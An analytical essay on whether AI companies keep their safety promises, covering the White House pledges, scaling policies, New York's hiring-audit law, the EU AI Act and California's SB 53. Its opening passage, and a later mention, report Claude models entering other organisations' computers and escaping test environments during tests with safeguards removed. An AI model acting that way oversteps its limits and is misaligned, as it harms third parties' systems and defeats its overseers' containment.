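Companies sometimes have good reason to disable a guardrail, such as to test how dangerous a model could be without it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses the incidents mentioned earlier, in which Claude models entered other organisations' computers during such tests. The company had deliberately removed the cybersecurity safeguards. In three of the incidents, an outside contractor's test environment was also wrongly connected to the internet. Anthropic called this a security failure and also blamed the models' willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. No consumer was using these models, but the incidents show the risk of disabling one safeguard when another can fail.

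Customers can also receive a product with fewer safeguards. Anthropic said in response to the voting test that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the testers had partly used the interface for software developers. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on Claude's ordinary website. Even if Anthropic is right, many people use Claude through other companies' apps, which connect through the developer interface, and can't tell which safeguards are running.

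The most serious allegation of this kind is against OpenAI. In October 2025 Adam Raine's parents amended their complaint to say that the company had weakened its rules before he died. They allege that in 2024 OpenAI stopped instructing ChatGPT to refuse conversations about suicide and instead instructed it to keep the user talking, and that in February 2025 the company removed suicide from its list of prohibited topics. OpenAI may have had an innocent reason, since a flat refusal can make a person in distress feel abandoned and clinicians often advise against it. Internal records of why the company changed the rules would be much better evidence than the rules themselves.

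## Do companies keep their voluntary commitments?

Companies' promises are as hard to check from outside as their guardrails, because the companies supply most of the evidence. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough attempt to check them in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scoring all 16 companies that made the eight White House promises: the original seven, eight that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

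The researchers split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording of the original text. One is whether a company has a programme for detecting disloyal staff. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, counting only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their colleagues.

The average company satisfied about 53% of the indicators (the published abstract says 54%). OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%.

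Companies did best on watermarks and other ways of marking AI-made sound and pictures, with an average of 92%. But half of them made no models that produce sound or pictures, and got the points automatically. The other half averaged 84%. The average was only 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws and 17% for protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives 22.9% for weights, but 17% is the figure that fits the companies' individual scores.)

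### What the scores can't show

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which is different from finding a broken promise. Only one of the eight promises was to publish anything. A company might guard its weights well and say nothing about it, since a detailed description would help thieves. Some of the 16 companies hardly develop models and have few weights to protect. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each satisfied two of the three indicators on weights, so a company can evidently disclose something about its security without compromising it.

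A point also doesn't always mean that a company kept its commitment, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company was also doing something that worked against the commitment. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Eight months after the scoring period ended, Reuters published internal rules that allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Wang and colleagues had little choice but to score this way, because the White House text did not define what would count as protecting children.

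The scores also don't show that a promise changed what a company did. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, but they would probably have done so anyway, since it is good advertising. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%. Membership may have helped, but it is just as likely that companies already working this way were the first to sign and join. To find out, researchers would have to compare signatories with similar companies that promised nothing, as King and Lenox did for chemical makers. Wang and colleagues suggest the easier step of having each company report after six months what it has done differently because of its promises.

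### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and covers more than promises. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence available up to 3 June 2026. No company got an overall grade above C+.

| Company | Overall grade | Signed the Seoul commitments in 2024? | Has published a safety framework? |
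|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | Yes, as Zhipu | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | No | No |
| xAI | F | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | No | No |
| Mistral | F | Yes | No |

The grades measure how close each company comes to what the experts think safety requires, so a company can fail without breaking any promise, as DeepSeek may have done.

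Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has also long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several of its experts share its worries. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Two indicators can't account for the difference between a C+ and an F, but the experts could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades secret. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly and leave safety controls to the customer.

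The grades are best read as informed opinion. The index also makes factual claims that anyone can check, including the serious claim that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models become too dangerous.

### Missing and late documents

The promise companies made at Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025 is much easier to check than the White House promises, because a missing document is obvious. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12. Companies that had little reason to write a framework before Seoul have since written one, which is some evidence that a specific promise with a deadline can work.

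But Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline. This is the clearest breach in the record because recognizing it doesn't depend on interpreting a vague phrase. Mistral seems to have faced few consequences. In November it was welcome to sign the Paris Call, which contains further promises about safety.

xAI published a draft in time for the deadline, missed its own date for finishing it, and released a final version in August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, nothing in it connects a crossed threshold to a decision about release. xAI has published a framework, then, but one that leaves out much of what the promise was for.

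Time reported in August 2025 that 60 members of the UK parliament had accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about safety testing. The company had let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro in March but did not publish its safety document for the model until weeks later. Google said it was keeping its commitments, and it had labelled the March version "experimental". Because companies choose such labels themselves, they can also decide when their duty to publish begins.

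### How Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause

Anthropic's framework is the best test of the index's claim about pauses, because the company publishes every version with a list of changes. Anthropic originally promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until adequate safeguards were ready.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 24 February 2026, replaced this with narrower promises that depend on competitors. These promises cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could produce two years' worth of AI progress, at the recent rate, in one year.

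| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make that argument for its own | To delay until it is at least as safe as they are |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

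Anthropic does not promise in any of these to pause if the race is close and even one rival is careless. A pause would hurt Anthropic most in that situation, which is also the one that people who worry about a race have in mind.

The index is right that Anthropic weakened its pledge, but the pledge was already less firm than many people thought. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version had an escape clause, which let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the clause to cover any developer about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start with strict requirements and could lower them if rivals were lax. Under the new policy, it starts with looser ones and will raise them if rivals raise theirs or if it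 is well ahead.

Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards. It also added a public list of safety goals and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some that only its staff can use. In the report, Anthropic must state whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Outsiders have to review the report only in certain circumstances, so the company still mostly assesses itself.

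### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer stops while others carry on, the least careful companies will set the pace, and the one that stopped will lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic (2026) gave two more reasons in its announcement. First, the company had expected its thresholds to alert governments and persuade them to act, but the test results were ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Second, it found that a single company might be unable to implement the safeguards it had sketched for future models. It cites the research organisation RAND, which says that protecting model weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

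In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, writes that Anthropic expected a fair chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and that meeting the requirements attached to them could have meant pausing for years. He argues that this put pressure on the company's risk assessments. Anthropic judged its own models, and because it would have to stop if it declared one dangerous, it had a strong reason not to.

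This is a good reason to distrust the old policy, but it counts just as much against any framework in which a company assesses itself. An outside assessor would remove the temptation while keeping the pause. Anthropic says third parties with authority over all developers would be the best way to carry out its recommendations. Williams and Freund reply that, by this logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

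The argument about rivals also explains only some of the changes. Pausing gives competitors an advantage, but keeping many other promises doesn't. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have guaranteed a minimum number of safety staff, or required its board to approve the most capable models. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised that staff with ordinary clearance would see the full risk reports. By July, it promised the full reports to only some employees (at least 200) and a lightly edited version to the rest. The company said that some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely, which may be true, but the original promise had lasted less than five months.

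Not every revision went in this direction. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, the power to approve outside reviewers. The July version also says that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in situations its promises don't cover.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

In a narrow sense, Anthropic did not break its commitments. It changed the policy openly, through a procedure the policy allowed, and by its own account it had not yet had to choose between pausing and falling behind less careful rivals.

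Some people had relied on assurances about the policy as well as its text. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic writes that Anthropic employees said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Another says that people chose careers based on it. Karnofsky replies that he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what, but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

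Williams and Freund initially opposed the change but came to accept it, because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. That seems right as a judgement of Anthropic's options in February 2026, but it is little comfort to anyone who was counting on the promise, since the company withdrew it before it could serve its purpose.

A smaller case came the year before. On 14 May 2025, about a week before it switched on stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves those safeguards had to stop. It had already excluded the most sophisticated employees working for foreign states, and it now excluded sophisticated insiders in general. The company said that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk. Karnofsky writes that stopping such employees would have been unrealistic in the time available.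 Both explanations may be true, but an outsider sees a company changing a requirement it would have struggled to meet, days before the requirement applied.

The same policy is also the best evidence that a voluntary promise can change a company's conduct. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse for chemical and biological weapons without a policy much like it. Researchers gave priority to the filters described earlier largely because the policy required them, and product teams, customer support and outside partners had to cooperate to keep the filters running. He isn't sure the result was worth so much effort, and thinks the policy may have drawn attention away from duller security work. Karnofsky is an insider praising a project he worked on, but his account is specific, and he volunteers the project's failures too.

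Anthropic probably kept the promise that required filters and rewrote the one that could have required a long pause because it could afford the filters but could not have afforded the pause.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, said that the company would not release a model whose risk stayed above "medium" after safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, the April 2025 version lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards in response to rivals' releases if it says so publicly, if the overall risk of severe harm doesn't increase, and if it remains more protective than its rivals. The public announcement is the most useful of these conditions. But OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and its leaders can overrule the internal group that advises on safety.

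The institute's experts say that Google DeepMind has in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta has retreated too. They see a general pattern in which no company has to apply its rules strictly if its competitors don't. If so, the least cautious company sets the standard for all of them.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who was one of the graders, goes further, saying in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute that companies are now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The documents don't support that claim. They allow a company to go ahead in some circumstances when it can't show that a model is safe, which is still worrying. At Anthropic, the board and the trust must both approve a decision to go ahead if it depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous.

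Around the middle of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, provided that the leading companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time and could verify it. Neither said what would trigger a pause or who would decide when to end it. A company could hardly break such a promise, because its conditions may never be met.

### Transparency and elections

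Companies have also become less open, though openness demands less of them than a pause. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models, from training data to effects on users. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

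Part of the fall comes from changes to the index, which added harder questions and several secretive companies. Even so, the fall is hard to reconcile with the idea that public promises steadily raise standards. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, which did best on the White House promises, scored in the middle. The researchers suspect that these companies disclose enough to avoid embarrassment and gain nothing by disclosing more. IBM's score makes commercial secrecy a weak excuse for other companies, although IBM has less to lose from disclosure than those competing to build the most capable model.

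In February 2024, twenty technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, signed an accord on deceptive AI-made content in that year's elections. Seven more joined later. The companies promised to develop ways to detect and label such content, and to respond when it appeared on their services.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute in New York, reviewed the results a year later in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI*. Many signatories had described steps they took, but the accord set no measures of success and required no independent check, so the public couldn't tell how fully the companies had kept their commitments. Senator Mark Warner had written to the companies during the campaign and had also complained that their answers lacked detail about enforcement.

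Elon Musk, the owner of X, one of the signatories, set a bad example in July 2024 when he reposted on X a video in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her candidacy. The video's creator had called it a parody, but Musk didn't mention this in his post.

Election deepfakes were less widespread than feared, and the accord deserves little of the credit. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 cases of AI use in elections that year. They found that half were not meant to deceive, and that people could have made most of the deceptive content cheaply without AI. When harm is smaller than expected, it is hard to tell from the outcome whether companies kept their promises.

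### The warnings at OpenAI

The 2026 hack of Hugging Face may prove a harder test because, according to Duball, OpenAI did not heed warnings from its staff.

Warnings look clearer after an accident than before it. Staff at a large company raise many concerns, and it would help to know how many similar ones were not followed by an accident. Whether OpenAI kept its commitments depends on where these warnings went. Under its framework, an internal advisory group reviews a model's capabilities and whether its safeguards are adequate, then makes a recommendation. If the warnings never reached the group, the framework failed to do its job. If they did and the company's leaders overruled the group, the leaders may have broken no rule, because the framework allows them to overrule it. The class-action lawsuit over the hack could bring out records that show what happened to the warnings.

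OpenAI's safety testing also has a gap for models still inside the company. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Some of the year's incidents involved models that got out of test environments, and outside testing on that schedule comes too late for those.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, the pressure to loosen a limit came from the government rather than from competition or deadlines, as in the cases so far. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. Anthropic kept its limits and lost the contract. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that threaten the security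 of military systems.

Other companies had already loosened their limits on military use. OpenAI deleted a general ban on military uses from its rules in January 2024, and Google dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. Anthropic had also sought military work and was defending only two specific limits.

The courts have disagreed about the designation, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California found that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel version, made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the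 full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

This is the clearest case of an AI company keeping a limit despite serious consequences, but it is also a warning against relying on such limits. Four days after the appeals court ruled, Dario Amodei signed an accord at the White House under which companies are to police themselves. At the time, the same government was penalising his company for a restriction the company had set on its own product.

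A company that keeps a limit in its contract may also not know whether the customer respects it. The Future of Life Institute recounts that journalists asked Amodei about Claude's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed about 120 children during the campaign against Iran. He said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human had made the final decision. To check that for itself, Anthropic would need to see more of what the military does with Claude, but that access would make the company look even more like the risk the Pentagon described in court.

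## Do legal duties work better than promises?

Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause because it had written the promise itself. A company can't repeal a law, but lawmakers can make it vague, postpone it or leave it unenforced. The record of weakened promises is therefore a reason to legislate only if legal duties have worked better. Researchers have studied this most closely in New York City, which in July 2023 became the first place to make companies audit commercial hiring software for bias.

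### What New York City's bias audit computes

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using software to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants who live in the city about the software at least ten business days before using it. The law places these duties on employers and employment agencies, not on the vendors who build most of these tools.

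The auditor's main task is to compute an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. The city's rules give an example of a tool that picks applicants for interview, which includes these groups:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50% | 0.97 |
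| Asian | 616 | 302 | 49% | 0.95 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |

If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor also compares men with women, and combined groups such as Black women and white men. Some of these groups are so small that one person can shift the result. In the city's example, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, an impact ratio of 0.79, and selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which avoids misleading ratios but means some minorities rarely appear in the results.

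The impact ratio is a version of demographic parity, so it doesn't show whether the tool picks people who can do the job. The law doesn't require tests for bias by age or disability. It also sets no minimum ratio. In another of the city's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit" and white applicants have a ratio of 0.58. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool, although applicants could still sue under other discrimination laws.

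Software can do most of this work. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe a program that their auditing firm built to do it. The harder decisions are how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, and the rules largely leave these to the auditor, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. New York's law therefore mostly requires an automated check that an employer could have run voluntarily.

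### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the audits as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

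The researchers couldn't show that any of the silent employers had broken the law, though this looks like mass disobedience. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. A bank that gives a program's score 40% of the weight, and the résumé and interview 30% each, needs an audit, but a bank that uses the same program and weights all three equally doesn't. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders can't see the weights it uses.

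Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Others may not have used such software, or may have sent their notices by email, which the law allows. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because no one can tell from a missing audit whether an employer is obeying the law.

Employers that did need an audit had a reason not to publish it. A low impact ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, while the fine for not publishing is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so the fines could in theory reach about $547,500 a year, but a discrimination case can cost far more. In a related study, auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8, as one would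 expect if employers with bad results kept them private.

The law did change how some employers hired. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some stopped using the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used the tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Few ethics toolkits have evidence of a similar effect. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because the law does not require audits of the human recruiters who may have replaced the software.

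### What the published audits miss

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting the audits that employers, vendors and auditors had posted by November 2024. They found 116, of which 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding that very few ratios were low, because each audit contains many ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53%.

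Missing information makes the results hard to trust. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could be if all of these applicants belonged to the group in question. On that extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8, compared with 28% if these applicants resembled the others.

When an employer has too few real records, the rules allow an auditor to use "test data". Some audits used a random-number function to invent applicants' scores. Random scores favour no group on average, so a test like this will usually make a tool look fair even if it treats real applicants unfairly.

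Auditors may also combine records from different employers and jobs, which can hide disparities in individual positions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. One vendor, pymetrics, had screened all the applicants with online games. Overall, its software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when the researchers examined each position separately, 10.6% of those with enough data had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to these positions.

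In Dunham (2026), *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Bana explains that a model could select too many members of one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, yet look balanced on average. US employment law applies to each job separately, so an employer could pass the city's audit and still be liable for discrimination. The pymetrics study is also limited because only about 40% of applicants reported their race.

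An audit can also miss unfairness if it compares only the start and end of the hiring process. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined the public employment agency in Barcelona, where women made up 51.5% of the people who registered and 49.8% of those hired. It concludes that a New York-style audit would find no significant disparities there, but it found five in the steps between registration and hiring, including an impact ratio of 0.786 in shortlisting for mid-salary jobs.

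### Two years of weak enforcement

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints, but applicants can't complain about software they don't know an employer is using. In a December 2025 audit, the State Comptroller called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

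The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and has since gained money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) warns companies to expect tougher enforcement under the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Better inspectors could catch more employers who ignore the law, but the city would have to rewrite its rules to make employers audit tools that the definition leaves out, or to require a better test of discrimination than the impact ratio.

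Making a check compulsory does not improve it. New York's experience is good evidence against laws that combine a narrow metric, wide discretion for employers and passive enforcement, but not against laws that avoid these mistakes.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is much broader. It bans some uses of AI and regulates "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants. Providers of these systems must manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. But providers first decide for themselves which risk category a system belongs to, as Hollanek and colleagues explain. New York employers have similar discretion, although European authorities can challenge a provider's classification.

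The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Independent experts, with comments from about 1,000 participants, drafted a code of practice that explains how providers can do this. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did, must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

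A company that signs the safety chapter must write a safety framework and give it to the European Commission's AI Office, along with a report on each new model. This arrangement is close to the "enforced self-regulation" that Ayres and Braithwaite described. The Commission gained the power to fine these providers only on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

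For high-risk systems, much of the detail will come from technical standards. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the Act. Committees at European standards bodies write the standards, and employers usually pay for their experts to take part, so large companies can afford to send more. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that more than half of the 143 members of the main AI committee worked for companies or consultancies. These members' influence matters most where the committee has to decide how much bias is acceptable.

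The committees missed their deadlines, and the Commission gave the lack of standards as a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties, most of which were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July moved the duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses such as hiring, and the later one covers AI built into regulated products such as toys and lifts. Europe therefore postponed its closest equivalent to the New York law days before it was due to apply. Lawmakers can back out of commitments as companies do, but they have to vote on it in public.

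The same amendment added a ban after the outcry over Grok's sexual images. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission. Compliance is easier to check than with the duty to manage bias, because an inspector can upload a volunteer's photograph and see what the app does with it. The ban will be harder to enforce against anonymous app makers abroad or people who run an open model on their own computers. It is too new for anyone to have measured its effects.

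### When a safety framework becomes a legal duty

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, makes parts of the voluntary safety frameworks compulsory. Its strictest rules apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must publish a framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

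SB 53 would have made little difference to Anthropic's decision to rewrite its pledge. The law punishes a company for breaking its framework, but the company still chooses its own thresholds and can loosen them if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the group had misread an ambiguous passage. Before SB 53, such a dispute could only have harmed the company's reputation. Now the state can sue over it, though a campaign group's allegation is not enforcement, and a $1 million penalty would be small for OpenAI.

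New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The timing suggests that the laws had some effect, although competition and new capabilities also give companies reasons to revise their frameworks. The institute adds that the frameworks have "weak teeth", since some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Four of the five companies also weakened their pledges to pause. The laws require companies to publish frameworks but not to promise a pause, so these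 changes are roughly what we would expect if companies did little more than the law required.

### Lawsuits

People who say AI has harmed them can also go to court, often under laws older than the technology. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says he was turned down for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its screening software, and alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. The judge has ruled that Workday can be treated as an employer under federal discrimination law, because it does screening that its customers would otherwise do. In June 2026, the company was also facing claims under California law (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*).

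Unlike New York's audit, a lawsuit can hold the vendor responsible for its tool and require both sides to hand over internal records. It also concerns what happened to applicants, so an employer can't win just by producing an audit summary. But three years after Mobley sued, the court had not decided whether the software discriminated. Many cases also settle, as the families' cases against Character.AI did.

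Applicants also need some reason to suspect the software. In 2023 a tutoring company, iTutorGroup, paid $365,000 to settle a federal case that accused it of automatically rejecting women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant had noticed when she reapplied with a later date of birth and got an interview. Few people would think to try this, and it would reveal little about a program that infers age or race from many small clues.

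Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that civil rights law is still one of the few tools for holding employers accountable for automated decisions. Burrows is especially concerned about disparate impact claims, which let an applicant challenge a test that screens out one group disproportionately and doesn't measure what the job requires, even if the employer meant no harm. The Trump administration opposes such claims. Private applicants can still bring them, but have much less money for experts and lawyers than a federal agency does.

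### The case against regulation

Critics of regulation can point to its cost. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that complying would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical €170,000 high-risk system, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. A company without a quality-management system might have to spend up to €330,000 to set one up. These are forecasts, and because the high-risk duties have been postponed, nobody can yet compare them with actual spending.

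The evidence on delay is stronger. New York's council began work on its hiring law in early 2020, and the law took effect in July 2023, after the city postponed it twice. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the rules for hiring software will apply more than six and a half years later. Supporters of self-governance predicted such delays when they warned about the pacing problem. Industry also contributed to the delays. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties, and they got 16 months for uses such as hiring.

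In 2024 California passed two laws against deceptive election deepfakes, and in August 2025 a federal judge struck down both. Christopher Kohls, who had made the Kamala Harris parody that Musk reposted, had sued the state, and X joined the challenge. The judge ruled that federal law prevented the state from making websites remove such posts, and that a ban on distributing them violated the right to free speech. A voluntary commitment can therefore sometimes do what a law can't, because a company can remove a misleading political video that the US government could not order it to remove. Sexual deepfakes have less legal protection. A federal law passed in 2025 requires websites to take down intimate images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

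The Future of Life Institute ranked Mistral last in its summer 2026 index although the company is based in the European Union, a result the institute calls "European dissonance". The ranking shows that being based in a strictly regulated market, and signing the code of practice, had not made Mistral as open as its competitors. But it doesn't compare companies that are subject to the AI Act with companies that aren't, because the Act applies to every company that offers a model in the EU, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which came first and second. The institute also stopped collecting evidence two months before the Commission could impose fines. And it marked Mistral down for not publishing a safety framework, while the code mainly requires a company to give one to the AI Office.

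### Before and after a law

To find out whether a law changes conduct, researchers need to know what companies did before it. For AI, such evidence is scarce. Gerchick and colleagues found 2023 and 2024 versions of 13 New York audit reports, but some used data from the same period, and many didn't identify the version of the tool. Even a perfect comparison of the two years would begin after the law took effect. The employers' decisions to give up their hiring software provide some before-and-after evidence, but nobody has counted those employers. Regulators' cases include a clear change at one company, X, which repaired its age check as soon as Ofcom examined it.

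No study compares how New York employers' treatment of applicants changed after the law took effect in July 2023 with how it changed elsewhere over the same period. The records that Bommasani and colleagues used end in December 2022, but later records from the same vendor might show whether hiring changed more in New York than in other cities. For SB 53, researchers could compare developers just above and just below the $500 million limit, though few companies are close to it.

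Europe can still prepare a better test because its high-risk duties for hiring software do not apply until December 2027. Before then, researchers and regulators can record how the software treats applicants. If they wait until the duties take effect, they will face the same problem as the researchers in New York.
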